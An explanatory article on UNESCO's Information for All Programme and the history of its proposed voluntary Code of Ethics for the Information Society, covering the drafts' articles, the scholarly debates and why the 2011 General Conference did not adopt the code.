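# UNESCO's Information for All Programme, information ethics and the proposed Code of Ethics for the Information Society

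## How information ethics became a UNESCO priority

The Information for All Programme (IFAP) is an intergovernmental programme of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It began work on 1 January 2001 and deals with access to information and the effects of digital technology on societies. Information ethics is one of its priorities. This is the study of the moral questions that arise when people make, share, control and use information and information technology. A council of elected member states (26 since late 2001) plans IFAP's activities, chooses its project areas and helps to find money for them. The council cannot adopt an international text in UNESCO's name and has no formal say over the rest of UNESCO's programme. It proposed a voluntary Code of Ethics for the Information Society, which came before UNESCO's General Conference in 2011 but was not adopted.

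### How a text becomes UNESCO policy

The General Conference, which brings together all member states (195 in 2015), meets every two years. It decides the budget and programme and adopts UNESCO's international texts. Between sessions, the Executive Board, made up of 58 states elected by the Conference, meets about every six months to prepare the next session and follow up on the last one. The Secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff under a Director-General, does much of the drafting. A programme council such as IFAP's can write and recommend a text, but only the General Conference can adopt it as an international text of UNESCO.

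Every state has one vote in the Conference, whatever its size or its contribution to the budget, but votes on such texts are rare. According to *Information for All?* (Pohle, 2016), a doctoral thesis on UNESCO's information policy between 1990 and 2003, the member states now usually settle these matters by consensus, after long negotiation. A few determined governments can therefore hold up a text that most of the others would accept.

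IFAP's creation went through these stages quickly. Specialists from two older programmes, one for libraries and archives and one for computing, drafted an outline in 1999. The Board approved it that October, and the Conference authorised the new programme in November. The Secretariat then asked all member states for comments and received them from 26. The Board approved the final statutes in October 2000. That decision only set up a programme, and it is harder to get approval for texts on how governments should behave.

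Such texts differ in force. A convention binds the states that ratify it, once enough of them have done so. A recommendation is a fairly detailed, non-binding guide to good practice, which governments may interpret and apply selectively. A declaration is a looser statement of good intentions, which governments do not sign and which has no legal force. According to Pohle, the Secretariat prefers conventions, while member states often push for something weaker. A voluntary code of ethics fits none of these types. Its force would depend on who chose to accept it, and companies and associations could do so as well as governments. Approval by the General Conference would give the code standing but no legal effect.

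### What Pohle could see

Pohle's thesis is the main evidence for how ethics reached UNESCO's agenda. She used drafts, minutes, memos and emails to try to establish who proposed an idea and whether it made it into the adopted text. Many of the files were still within UNESCO's twenty-year closure period, and she needed special permission to read them. She found some files in abandoned cupboards after the communication and information staff had moved offices in 2013, but she never found others.

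She also interviewed 17 people, 12 of them current or former UNESCO staff, and used their statements only where another interviewee or a document supported them. This method is good for finding out what happened inside the Secretariat but weaker on why governments took the positions they did, because UNESCO's files hold what delegations submitted and said in meetings, not what ministries discussed at home. Pohle had worked for UNESCO as a consultant. Her study stops in 2003, four years before the first draft of the Code.

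### The INFOethics conferences

The earliest trace Pohle found is a memo of April 1994, in which Yves Courrier, a UNESCO official, proposed a worldwide reflection on the ethics of producing and using information. He was thinking of professional ethics, with principles that journalists, information specialists and computer experts could share now that their fields were converging. It is unclear whether the memo led to anything, and Courrier told Pohle that he never received a reply. In July 1995 UNESCO's library and archive programme held a small expert meeting on access to electronic information. It covered only the legal and ethical problems of libraries and archives, and the participants recommended a larger meeting.

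UNESCO was receptive to the idea because Federico Mayor, then Director-General, was expanding work on ethics across the organisation. It set up a bioethics committee in 1993 and a commission on the ethics of science and technology in 1998. The larger meeting became the first INFOethics congress, held in Monaco in March 1997 with some 250 participants and 35 speakers. Philippe Quéau, a French telecommunications engineer, organised it. UNESCO had recruited him the year before to run its information and informatics division.

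Most of the argument in Monaco was about ownership and how far private interests should give way to public ones in the use of information. Several American experts and industry representatives argued that the private sector should lead. That view almost disappeared at the second and third conferences, in 1998 and 2000. The speakers included critics of commercial control such as Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and the subjects widened to include privacy, content control and freedom of expression. More than 300 people attended in 2000, after regional workshops in Addis Ababa, Beijing, Vienna and Rio de Janeiro.

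The conferences are sound evidence that UNESCO's staff and a circle of specialists had taken up information ethics, but not that agreement was growing more widely. Quéau wanted a strong public domain online and wider exceptions to copyright, and Pohle shows that he brought in people who shared many of his convictions, some of whom he had worked with before. She finds that member states took only a marginal part, so the conferences provide very little evidence of what governments would accept. Some Western governments had been wary from the beginning because they suspected that authoritarian states would use talk of norms to argue for more control over information.

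UNESCO never defined information ethics. Pohle distinguishes three ways in which people used the term in these debates. Most used it to mean an open dialogue about shared values. For Quéau and his allies, it was also a counterweight to commercial interests. Some took it to mean a code of conduct made up of laws or strict, enforceable rules. Pohle sees these different uses as a source of misunderstanding. A government can be willing to pay for a dialogue but oppose a code.

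### What IFAP was to do about ethics

One of the six objectives in IFAP's founding documents was to get countries to consider and debate together the ethical, legal and social problems the information society brings. The objective did not include making rules of any kind. The documents also set out five areas of activity, from information policy to training, but none of them has ethics in its title. During the drafting, the Dutch national commission for UNESCO complained that the objectives and areas did not match.

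Pohle thinks the programme tried to provide both practical help for poorer countries and policy debate that mainly interested richer ones, without the means for either. She argues that governments were slow to fund the debate because it either did not concern them or pointed towards policies, such as copyright exceptions for online content, that went against their economic interests. The drafters also dropped a plan for a panel of 30 independent experts because they feared it would leave the council with nothing to do but say yes or no. In 2007, evaluators found that the council had too little specialist knowledge and recommended an advisory board much like the dropped panel. IFAP did eventually get a group of experts on ethics, the Information Ethics Working Group (IEWG).

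### Six years for a recommendation

While IFAP was taking shape, the Secretariat was also trying to get governments to agree on principles for the internet. This effort ran into a dispute from the 1970s and 1980s, when many developing countries, with Soviet support, had used UNESCO to call for a New World Information and Communication Order in which Western media would dominate less. The United States left the organisation in 1984, Britain and Singapore followed, and UNESCO lost about a third of its budget.

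When the Secretariat proposed a body of principles for cyberspace to the Executive Board in 1996, with a list of subjects running from encryption to labour law, the Austrian delegate reminded the Board of that episode and urged it to think hard before acting. The Chinese delegate welcomed the prospect of norms. He wanted them to stop violent, pornographic or racist material and anything that interfered with other countries' sovereignty, which was largely what the sceptics feared. Several states said that UNESCO should collect examples of good practice and not set norms.

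In November 1997 the General Conference authorised work on a recommendation, but only after a working group of eight countries had toned down the resolution. A dispute then broke out within the Secretariat. In 1999 Mayor set up a second team, on cyberspace law, which tried to take over the drafting. In an internal memo, the team accused Quéau's division of a "neo-communist and libertarian" ideology and of confusing the public interest with making information free of charge. Partly because of this dispute, the Secretariat had no draft to present to the Conference that year. The draft presented in 2001 failed to win consensus. The Conference adopted the text in the autumn of 2003, after several rounds of consultation and much rewriting of the disputed paragraphs.

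It is hard to establish exactly who the opponents were. Pohle's article *UNESCO and INFOethics* (2015) refers to "fierce opposition by some member states" but does not name them in its introduction. Her thesis places the Secretariat on one side and certain member states, observers and the United States, which did not rejoin UNESCO until 2003, on the other. The grounds for the opposition are clearer. Opponents objected generally to UNESCO making norms for the internet, and also to the Secretariat's view of information as a public good, which had implications for copyright and commerce.

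The emphasis on languages seems to have helped by giving developing countries a reason to care about the text and by making a direct conflict with the United States less likely. The second point deserves some caution because Pohle's source for it is Divina Frau-Meigs, a communication scholar who was also her co-supervisor.

The adopted text reflects the bargaining. In the 25 paragraphs of UNESCO's *Promotion and use of multilingualism and universal access to cyberspace* (2003), the General Conference asks governments to support content in many languages, affordable internet access, and the digitisation of public-domain material. The copyright provisions are cautious and fall far short of what Quéau had hoped for. They limit exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of a work, as existing treaties already required.

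Paragraph 22 matters most for the later Code. In it, the Conference encourages "voluntary, self-regulatory, professional and ethical guidelines" among information producers, users and service providers, with due respect for freedom of expression. Governments had thus supported ethical guidelines written by others, but had not asked UNESCO to write any.

UNESCO's work on cultural diversity went very differently in the same years. The Conference adopted a declaration in 2001 and a binding convention in 2005, despite American opposition. By Pohle's account, that campaign had a strong coalition of governments and civil society groups, led at first by France and Canada. The cyberspace text was largely the Secretariat's own project, and its staff lacked comparable allies to help persuade member states. American hostility therefore cannot fully explain the difference. The lack of governments willing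 to fight for the text probably mattered as much.

### Action Line C10 and the list of priorities

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a United Nations summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, gave UNESCO a formal role in information ethics. *In Search of a Code of Global Information Ethics* (Capurro and Britz, 2010) summarises what the summit's texts say about ethics. The Geneva Declaration of Principles has two paragraphs on the subject, which call for respect for human rights and oppose abusive uses of technology. Action Line C10 of the Geneva Plan of Action covers the ethical dimensions of the information society. It calls for an information society "subject to universally held values" and for everyone involved to raise awareness, promote the common good and continue research. Capurro and Britz do not list a code among these actions.

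UNESCO became the lead facilitator for this line, which gave it good standing to call people together but little else. *Action Line C10*, a running record kept by the International Telecommunication Union, lists a UNESCO consultation in Paris in October 2006, which cited the Tunis Agenda as its basis, then a meeting every year from 2007 to 2015, and two more in 2017 and 2021. The meetings were open to all participants in the WSIS process, and those with recorded times all lasted less than two hours.

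Within IFAP, meanwhile, ethics went from being one of six objectives to being one of a few priorities. Capurro and Britz (2010) count three priorities, including the ethical, legal and societal implications of information and communication technologies. By April 2019 there were six, according to UNESCO's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the announcement of a panel at a WSIS meeting, and the ethics priority was called information ethics. Neither text gives the year in which the list changed.

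The ambition had also grown. IFAP's founders had asked for reflection and debate, but by 2010 Capurro and Britz described adopting a global code of ethics, based on regional discussions and agreements, as an important UNESCO aim in this field.

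## What the proposed code says, and the arguments about it

The code went through several versions. The *Proposed Code of Ethics for the Information Society* is a 2007 draft with a preamble and eleven articles. A later version reached the General Conference in 2011. The articles set out below come from the 2007 draft, so they do not show what the 2011 proposal contained.

The 2007 draft does not name an author. Andreas Krisch spoke at a conference in Strasbourg that September for EDRi, a European association of digital rights groups. He writes in his report for EDRi, *Human Rights in the Information Society* (2007), that the conference's organisers presented the draft. The organisers were UNESCO, its French national commission and the Council of Europe, the body behind the European Convention on Human Rights. This suggests that the draft came from UNESCO or people working for it, but does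 not establish who wrote it.

### The eleven articles of the 2007 draft

Article 1 defines the code as "a common framework" for commitments to ethical conduct. The code's five aims are to reaffirm the ethical side of the information society, foster respect for human rights, extend the public domain, allow for diverse content, and promote access to information and the means of communication.

Article 2 covers general values. Much of it follows Action Line C10 in WSIS's *Plan of Action* (2003), including the list of values from freedom and equality to respect for nature. The drafters added "the sovereign self-determination of peoples" to this list without giving a reason. A government could cite that phrase to justify controls on foreign content, which is the kind of use some Western governments had feared from the start. The article also protects privacy and freedom of thought, conscience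 and religion. Freedom of expression appears by name only in Article 3, which says voluntary guidelines should respect it.

Article 3 is mainly about privacy. Individuals should take steps to protect their own data, and organisations with access to personal data should comply with "international standards on fair information practices", though the article does not specify which ones. Governments and technical standards bodies should use both law and technology to give people control over their data. Anyone with information on the state of technology should publish as much of it as possible, so that the public can consider how to prevent uses that violate human rights.

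Article 4, on the public domain, says governments should establish a right of access to public records, with allowance for confidentiality, privacy and national security. Those who control scientific and historical data should grant the greatest possible access, and those in charge of works clearly in the public domain should make them freely available. Copyright owners would not have to give up any rights, but they should know how to waive some of them "if they so wish". The code also recommends developing alternative licences.

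Article 5 covers access, training and content. It supports open standards, networks open to content from all sources, and education in ethics as well as technical skills. It calls on governments and information providers to work together on local content in many languages and on technology that disabled people can use. It also says individuals should be ready to learn basic skills and should become familiar with the tools for filtering content at home or at work.

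The remaining articles set out how the code would operate. Under Article 8, a participant can adopt it informally, as a moral obligation, or become a signatory stakeholder. Signatories may add specific commitments on how they will carry out the code, and Article 6 requires them to apply these without discrimination. Article 7 provides that an observatory "could be established" to monitor, evaluate and make proposals, but does not identify who would run or fund it. Article 9 covers acceptance and publication, Article 10 allows stakeholders to agree on additional elements, and Article 11 lets a signatory withdraw at any time.

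The articles on conduct almost always use "should". The drafters used "shall", the usual verb for an obligation, mostly for procedure, such as informing the UNESCO Secretariat of an acceptance.

The text was unfinished, with square brackets in five places. Two contain comments from an "African meeting", probably the Tshwane conference of February 2007. One comment is that the privacy provisions are too general and should make clearer what individuals, organisations and governments each have to do. The other is a suggestion to be more specific about disadvantaged groups, such as disabled people. Two more mark a missing date and a missing website. The last, in Article 10, contains a question about whether changes to the code need a notice-and-comment procedure. This was a serious gap, because a signatory could not tell how others might change the code after it had joined.

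### What an internet provider would owe

Under the 2007 draft, an internet provider could become a signatory by informing the UNESCO Secretariat, without adding any specific commitments. It should then follow fair information practices, such as telling customers why it collects their data and letting them correct mistakes. The draft names no standard for these practices, so the provider could choose an undemanding one. It would still have to obey national data protection law, which might well require more.

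Under Article 5, governments should encourage providers to "consider" concessionary rates for schools, academic institutions, museums, archives and public libraries. Providers would have no obligation to schools or libraries, so a government could follow the article without any library getting a discount.

The provider could go further and deposit a specific commitment with UNESCO, such as a 30% discount for public libraries. Article 6 would then require it to "accord such treatment to all actors in the information society without discrimination". Read literally, this would entitle every customer to the library discount. The drafters presumably meant that the provider should treat all public libraries alike, but the wording does not settle this. A provider that made no specific commitments would arguably have no duty under Article 6.

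The draft does not ensure that anyone would check any of this. The Secretariat would receive the provider's declaration but have no duty to follow it up, and the observatory might never exist. The draft contains no complaints procedure or penalties. It also does not provide for a public list of signatories, so a library might never learn that its provider had signed.

The provider could easily withdraw from the code. It would notify the other signatories and, if asked, consult those with a "substantial interest" in its commitments. There is no notice period, and nobody could block the withdrawal. A library that relied on the discount could ask to be consulted only if it had also signed the code.

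### How the text had changed by 2010

*Ethical Foundations of Knowledge as a Commons* (Kuhlen, 2011), a paper first given in Seoul in October 2010, contains a later version of the code. Rainer Kuhlen, an information scientist at the University of Konstanz, had held the German UNESCO chair in communication for more than twelve years. He attributes this version to an informal working group invited by IFAP's Bureau, the council's steering group, but does not name the working group's members. In March 2010 the council said that the code should ideally be non-binding, a set of principles and values that states could use as a reference for their own national codes.

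This changed the code's purpose more than its legal force. The 2007 draft was already voluntary, but like a treaty it had signatories and a body to monitor them, and companies and associations could join on the same terms as governments. The council now wanted a reference text for states. Kuhlen mentions neither signatories nor a monitoring body, but his summary concentrates on access to information, so the working group may have kept some of these treaty-like features.

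Unlike Article 2 of the 2007 draft, the 2010 version names freedom of opinion and expression alongside freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It also defines information ethics as a "field of critical reflection" on ethical principles for the information society. UNESCO had not defined the term when it began its work on the subject.

The provision on government records shows how the drafters reused older text. UNESCO's 2003 recommendation called for a right of online access to these records, subject to intellectual property rights. The 2007 draft dropped both the word "online" and the reservation about intellectual property. By 2010 the provision included "online" again. The text also said member states should extend the public domain and prevent attempts to curtail access and usage rights, which is stronger than anything in the 2007 article.

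Kuhlen also mentions UNESCO's Global Ethics Observatory, which collects information on experts, institutions, courses and laws in the ethics of science and technology. It resembles the body in Article 7 only in name, and he gives it no role in checking whether anyone follows a code.

The working group's version was probably the basis of the 2011 proposal, but the council may have changed it again before submitting it. Kuhlen's summary therefore shows how the text was changing but cannot replace a point-by-point comparison with the final wording. UNESCO credits the 2011 proposal to the council as a body, so the credit does not show who drafted it.

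### What the regional meetings asked for

UNESCO held regional meetings on the subject from 2006 to 2008, partly to prepare the code. According to Capurro and Britz, one objective of the Hanoi meeting was to contribute to a draft code that the three previous conferences had "elaborated and discussed". This overstates what happened in at least one of them, since participants in Strasbourg "hardly discussed" the draft, according to EDRi's report. The goals that Capurro and Britz list from the Santo Domingo declaration do not include a code, and the only regional comments in the 2007 draft are from the African meeting.

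The Santo Domingo conference, in December 2006, brought together experts from about ten countries. Its declaration called for equal access to information, respect for privacy and measures against abusive uses of technology, which were all close to the WSIS texts. It paid particular attention to young people, and two of the nine goals concern their access to technology, their responsible use of it and their part in debates about its ethics.

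The Strasbourg meeting had an estimated fifty participants and produced the most detailed demands. The final recommendations of the *European conference on "Ethics and human rights in the information society"* (2007) have 18 points and rely heavily on law. They call on all states to join the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, which was open to countries outside Europe. They also call on designers to consider a technology's social consequences from the start, and on regulators to apply the precautionary principle to some technologies, as they do in environmental policy.

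The recommendations also favour codes of ethics "at all levels", with producers, service providers, search engines and discussion forums helping to write their own. They do not mention UNESCO's own draft. They are more specific than the 2007 draft about internet providers, calling for them to treat all content equally, whatever its source, owner or destination. They also support an observatory, but it would measure the effects of technology on ethical principles and encourage dialogue, with no list of signatories to monitor.

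About 70 participants met in Hanoi in March 2008 and agreed on priorities under three headings: universal access to information, freedom of expression, and privacy and personal protection. They issued their statement explicitly as a contribution to UNESCO's code. It also dealt with "deviant behaviour". Capurro and Britz point out that people may interpret this term differently under different moral and legal standards. Capurro and Britz's summaries of the Hanoi and Santo Domingo meetings are short, so they may omit subjects that were discussed.

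Capurro and Britz find the regional declarations similar on the surface but expect people to understand them differently. Privacy, for instance, is central in Western countries but has a different meaning in Buddhist traditions. Solidarity, social justice and indigenous knowledge also matter more in some regions than in others. They only sketch this argument, without comparing the declarations passage by passage.

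Even within a single region, people who agreed on a principle disagreed about what it required. According to Krisch, everyone in Strasbourg agreed that human rights were the ethical basis for any regulation. Some participants thought the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime could serve as a model for the world, but Krisch thought states should reject it because it lacked protections for privacy and civil rights. The final recommendations encouraged all states to ratify it.

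### Whether ethics can be put into a code

Capurro and Britz doubt that a code should be the main goal. They draw on the American philosopher John Ladd, who argued in 1985 that the idea of a code of ethics is a contradiction. For Ladd, ethics is essentially problematic, meaning its questions stay open to argument and people cannot settle them by consensus or decision. They can write down principles, but only as the temporary result of an argument.

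Ladd also argued, on practical grounds, that a professional code may inspire good conduct but can also make people complacent, provide cover for irresponsible behaviour and distract a profession from its real moral problems.

Capurro and Britz extend both objections to society as a whole. They argue that the issues are too complex to reduce to general principles, which people still have to interpret in practice. They also argue that principles that seem unequivocal could cut short the more careful discussion that ethics needs. But they call a common declaration "possible and necessary" for dealing with global issues, provided that deep and critical discussion supports it. Their model is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

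These positions are compatible if a declaration records what people have agreed so far and the discussion continues. But Ladd's claim of a contradiction is then much weaker. The wording of the Universal Declaration has been fixed since 1948, but people have kept arguing about what it means.

The practical objection is much more damaging to the 2007 draft. The internet provider in the example could advertise its signature without changing anything it did, and customers would have no easy way to find out. This danger is plausible, but Capurro and Britz do not cite a case in which a code had this effect. The draft is less vulnerable to the charge of dogmatism, since it allows additions and withdrawal and gives the observatory the task of making proposals.

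### Rights in law and knowledge as a commons

*Rapport général introductif* (Poullet and Rouvroy, 2007), the general report for the Strasbourg conference, is more favourable to shared principles. Yves Poullet and Antoinette Rouvroy, who worked at a research centre on information technology and law in Namur, Belgium, looked for values that governments had already accepted and found them in UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics. They grouped these values as dignity and autonomy, solidarity and social justice, and the duty to do good and avoid harm.

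They give two reasons for borrowing from bioethics. The first is that information ethics and bioethics both concern human identity and the position of individuals in relation to technology. The second is that UNESCO had reached agreement on bioethics by working through cases rather than starting from dogma.

The borrowing seems to have influenced the code. The Strasbourg recommendations name "dignity and autonomy, social justice and solidarity" as universal principles, and the 2010 version that Kuhlen quotes has the same list with freedom added. The similarity is too close to be a coincidence, though it does not show who brought the wording into the code.

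The bioethics declaration is also some evidence against Capurro and Britz, who associate autonomy and dignity more with Western traditions, because governments from every region accepted these terms in 2005. But those governments may not have understood the terms in the same way, and they might not accept the same principles where copyright and control over speech are at stake.

For Poullet and Rouvroy, stating values is only the first step. The law has to turn them into rights, and then particular groups, such as a booksellers' association, a research laboratory or Google, have to work out what they mean in practice. Codes of conduct belong at this last stage, alongside technical solutions and good practice.

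They also explain why voluntary choice does not protect privacy well enough. Poorer people may be tempted to sell their data, and once some people disclose information, those who refuse come under suspicion. Even a well-informed customer may therefore have little real choice. The 2007 draft calls for legislation, but it also relies on individuals to protect their own data and does not commit any government to a particular law. By this argument, the internet provider's signature would usefully supplement data protection law but would be a poor substitute for it.

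Kuhlen is more concerned with what UNESCO's texts contain than with their legal form. He sees a permanent contradiction in them between UNESCO's support for universal access and its acceptance of commercial interests in making knowledge scarce. The 1998 INFOethics conference called knowledge a public good, but UNESCO never officially approved that statement. Its 2003 recommendation instead adopted the narrower aim of access to government records and other public-domain material.

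He proposes to treat knowledge as a commons, a resource that belongs to everyone and that people use under agreed rules. Drawing on the economist Elinor Ostrom, he distinguishes a commons from a common pool, which is the resource before such rules exist. In his example, the riparian principle lets people take the water they need if they leave enough for others and do not spoil the rest. Knowledge needs different rules because people do not use it up. He argues that it lasts if people can use it freely, without the limits that preserve natural resources.

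Article 4 of the 2007 draft leaves owners to decide whether to waive any of their rights. Kuhlen would instead start from free access and allow commercial use if the public received sufficient compensation. He does not specify how much compensation would be sufficient or who would collect it. His argument is strongest for university research, which the public has often already paid for. It is harder to apply to novels, films or commercial software, whose makers may depend on sales to recover their costs.

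Kuhlen does not think that his proposal makes UNESCO's existing principles obsolete, and he also recommends a voluntary text, the Berlin Declaration on open access. Under the declaration, authors and rights holders must grant everyone a free and irrevocable right to use and distribute their work, and must deposit a complete copy in an online repository. Anyone can check whether an article meets these conditions, but compliance with most of the 2007 draft cannot be checked in this way. Almost 300 organisations, most of them scientific, had signed the declaration by the time he wrote, and he suggested that UNESCO sign it too. That number is good evidence that a voluntary text with definite conditions can attract signatories, but it does not show how much of their work they then made freely available.

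## Why the General Conference did not adopt the code

IFAP's council submitted the Code to the 36th session of the General Conference in 2011, and the Conference did not adopt it. It is less clear whether delegates voted the text down, took note of it, postponed it or sent it back for more work. The Conference's resolution and the summary records of its debate would best show what happened and why. The rest of this section relies on later, less direct evidence, mainly UNESCO's reports on its own work, one scholar's account of a related dispute and some leaked American cables. None of this evidence identifies a government that opposed the 2011 proposal.

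### What UNESCO reported afterwards

UNESCO (2013) reported to a United Nations commission that in 2012, as part of its work on Action Line C10, it had begun a "reflection process" for member states to widen understanding, build consensus and identify their main concerns. The report does not mention the Code. But UNESCO would have had little reason to build consensus if member states already agreed, so governments had probably disagreed in 2011, or too few had been ready to commit themselves.

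The most direct statement comes from *Building Inclusive Knowledge Societies* (Souter, 2014), a review of UNESCO's follow-up to WSIS. It states that member states had been discussing a possible code of ethics for the internet or for digital technology generally, but had not reached "any firm conclusions". UNESCO's summary for the WSIS review the same year, *10-Year WSIS Action Line Facilitator's Reports on the Implementation of WSIS Outcomes*, referred to a continuing discussion of "possible voluntary codes" for online conduct. The plural suggests that UNESCO no longer had one global text in mind.

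Neither account suggests a final rejection. If the Conference had voted against having any code, UNESCO could hardly have called the discussion open three years later. Delegates more likely took note of the proposal or asked for further work, though they could also have rejected this particular text and left the subject open. Both documents are UNESCO's accounts of its own performance, so it had a reason to describe a failure gently.

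The reflection process later produced document 190 EX/5 Part I D, whose number places it in the Director-General's periodic report to the Executive Board on the follow-up to earlier decisions and resolutions. *Resources*, a reading list from a UNESCO-funded project in North Macedonia, lists a report of that kind directly above the council's proposed Code. This evidence is thin, but it too is consistent with the Conference having asked the Secretariat to do more work on the subject.

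### Early support and early suspicion

Some governments supported IFAP before anyone proposed a code, but that support did not commit them to one. New Zealand, China, Tunisia and France drafted a General Conference resolution on what IFAP could contribute to the WSIS Plan of Action, according to a 2005 American cable published by the New Zealand news site Scoop. The resolution passed, and many states said the programme, which the American diplomats called "weak and under funded", needed strengthening.

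The idea of a text on ethics appears a few months later in another leaked cable, the US Mission to UNESCO's *UNESCO Communication and Information Update* (2006). During the IFAP council's meeting in March 2006, a Secretariat official asked the American delegation whether it would support a "moral" declaration on information ethics that would not be a formal instrument. He said that Chile and Peru were interested and guessed that France might be. The Americans mentioned this to more senior staff, who had heard only of a general discussion among IFAP's members. The Americans commented that Secretariat staff often came up with an idea and then lobbied countries to take it on.

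The cable is good evidence that the official made the approach, but only hearsay about what Chile, Peru or France wanted. It records no American answer to his question. It fits Pohle's account of the 2003 recommendation, which also began with the Secretariat and lacked allies among governments. The Code may have had the same weakness. By 2011 the governments on IFAP's council had formally backed it, but they made up only a small part of the General Conference.

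The approach also came at a bad time, as UNESCO's members were arguing about media freedom and respect for religion after a Danish newspaper had published cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad the previous autumn. The senior official told the Americans that some countries active in IFAP's debate had also pushed for ethics for journalists, which UNESCO's communication staff had reportedly opposed because it would hinder media freedom. In an April 2006 cable, the US Embassy in Paris (2006) reported that Libya had submitted a draft decision calling outright for an instrument in response to the cartoons, though Libya then postponed discussion of it.

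These disputes took place five years before the 2011 Conference, and neither was about the Code. But they show that some people inside UNESCO already associated talk of information ethics with pressure on the press, and that Americans were not the only ones who held this suspicion.

### Could a voluntary code restrict speech?

None of this evidence records an objection to the 2011 proposal itself. The earlier drafts and disputes over similar texts show only what governments and press groups could reasonably have objected to.

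The most serious objection is that governments could use the code to justify censorship. Under Article 2 of the 2007 draft, the *Proposed Code of Ethics for the Information Society*, participants should take "preventive measures, as determined by law, against abusive uses" of digital technology. The article mentions discrimination, intolerance, hatred, violence and exploitation. Many democracies have laws against some of these things, but the draft does not define hatred or intolerance, and it leaves the measures to national law. A government that treats criticism of its policies or of a religion as hatred could cite the article to suppress that criticism.

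Press groups had already objected to outsiders writing rules for the media. The International Press Institute (IPI) complained about draft proposals for the UN's 2001 World Conference against Racism. One proposal encouraged governments to set up national bodies that could serve as monitoring centres and help prepare codes of conduct. IPI feared that states would dictate what a media code contained. It also pointed out that Mayor, as Director-General, had accepted that no outsider should propose guidelines for such a code. On that principle, UNESCO should not have proposed even a voluntary code that covered journalists. The 2007 draft does not mention journalists, but its term "information producers" would include them.

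Supporters could reply that the Code was voluntary, that its drafts upheld freedom of expression, and that the 2007 preamble committed participants to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These safeguards protect people against restrictions by UNESCO itself, but much less against restrictions by their own governments. Kuhlen reports that the council even hoped states would draw on the text for national codes.

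A government could copy the provision on abusive uses into a national code and make news sites follow it. The provision would then be binding on journalists, even though the UNESCO Code is voluntary for governments. Many governments already censor journalists without UNESCO's help, but the Code would give them a respectable source to quote. This danger is smaller than critics sometimes suggest, though a government that cared about press freedom might still see no reason to take the risk for a text with so few practical benefits.

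### Duplication and UNESCO's role

A second objection is that the Code would repeat rights that international law already protects. Most of its principles come from the Universal Declaration and the WSIS texts, and a weaker restatement can do harm if governments quote it instead of the original. This objection became stronger after the Conference, when the UN Human Rights Council agreed in 2012 that people have the same rights online as offline. Souter writes that the agreement clarified how the two main human rights covenants apply to the internet, including the limits on rights that they allow.

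The best argument for a code is that it can reach companies, engineers and users as well as the states bound by human rights treaties. The 2007 draft would have reached those non-state groups, but the council later wanted a reference text for states. If the 2011 proposal followed that approach, the change meant to make the code easier for governments to accept also weakened this argument.

Governments may also have worried about giving UNESCO a larger part in internet policy, where its authority was already uncertain. Kuhlen remarks that one would have expected the UN to put UNESCO in charge of WSIS, but the UN chose the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Supporters could point to UNESCO's lead role on Action Line C10 and to the Conference's encouragement of ethical guidelines in 2003, but neither obliged governments to let UNESCO write the guidelines. The monitoring observatory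 in the 2007 draft would have given governments a more specific reason to worry.

The word "code" may also have had unwelcome associations by the autumn of 2011. That September, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed an international code of conduct for information security to the UN. According to Digital Watch's *International code of conduct for information security (proposal)* (2011), they wanted agreement on norms and rules for how states behave in the "information space". The two codes had separate origins and different aims, but a foreign ministry that distrusted the security proposal might have been warier of UNESCO's code a few weeks later. This is only a guess from the timing.

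### A policy paper in place of a code

The reflection process led to *UNESCO and the ethical dimensions of the Information Society*, which the Executive Board adopted at its 190th session in 2012 as part of the policy framework for UNESCO's international work. According to UNESCO, the paper offers approaches in four areas: partnerships to raise awareness, help for countries to build their own capacity, the ethics of accessing and using information, and research needs.

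This paper was much easier for governments to accept than a code. It guided UNESCO's work, whereas the Code described how governments, companies and individuals should behave. A government could approve research and training without accepting a standard that others might later use to judge its conduct. The paper also needed only the Board's approval, not the full Conference's.

The Secretariat then started a study of current and emerging ethical problems, in time for a WSIS review meeting in Paris in February 2013. It planned to pass the findings to UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, so information ethics was no longer a matter for IFAP alone.

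Participants at the Paris meeting adopted by consensus a final statement on information and knowledge for all. The General Conference endorsed it at its next session, in November 2013. So governments were willing to approve a general text on the information society, including one that companies and civil society groups had helped to write. They had much more difficulty agreeing on a resolution about the internet at the same session.

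### The dispute of November 2013

Before that session, the Executive Board returned to the subject under a narrower title, UNESCO's *Ethics and privacy in cyberspace* (2013). The focus on privacy is understandable given that, earlier that year, the press had begun to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its partners.

The Conference then debated a resolution on "Internet-related issues within the mandate of UNESCO", covering access to information, freedom of expression, privacy and the ethical dimensions of the information society. In *UNESCO and INFOethics*, Pohle reports a long argument over whether an international standard-setting instrument was needed and what it should contain. A significant number of member states worried about possible effects on national security, innovation and economic growth. The Conference adopted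 the resolution only after important changes to the text. Pohle's introduction does not name the states concerned or describe the changes.

This is probably the best indirect evidence about 2011. It concerns the same organisation and much the same subject only two years later, and many of the delegations probably held similar views on both occasions. It also corrects the impression given by the American cables, because the worries Pohle reports are about security and the economy, not censorship. Some governments may therefore have resisted international norms because they wanted to keep their own freedom of action. But the surveillance disclosures had made security a far more sensitive subject by 2013, so the same worries may not explain why the General Conference did not adopt the Code.

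The words "within the mandate of UNESCO" in the resolution's title limit the subject to matters the organisation already dealt with. Delegates may have added them to reassure states that did not want UNESCO to take on internet governance more widely, although such phrases are common in UN documents.

### From norms to research

After the Conference, UNESCO began a comprehensive study of the internet. The study covered the four subjects in the resolution's title and was to inform the next General Conference, in 2015, so it almost certainly resulted from the resolution. If the original proposal had called for an international instrument, the study was probably a compromise that kept the subject on the agenda for governments that wanted norms while committing the others only to research.

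In *Legal Position on the Right to be Forgotten*, Ronaldo Lemos describes a debate at a UNESCO council in November 2014 on whether people should be able to have information about themselves removed from public view online. Lemos, the director of a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, was one of five invited specialists. The debate followed from "resolution 52" of the 2013 Conference, which is probably the internet resolution.

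UNESCO also consulted widely on the study. UNESCO (2014) reports that it presented a draft at the WSIS review in Geneva in June 2014, invited comments by email and held an open consultation in Istanbul that September. The Code began more narrowly, in an informal working group, although regional meetings had discussed the subject beforehand. Wider consultation might have won the Code more support, but it might equally have exposed the disagreements sooner. A study, unlike a code, can describe opposing views without settling them.

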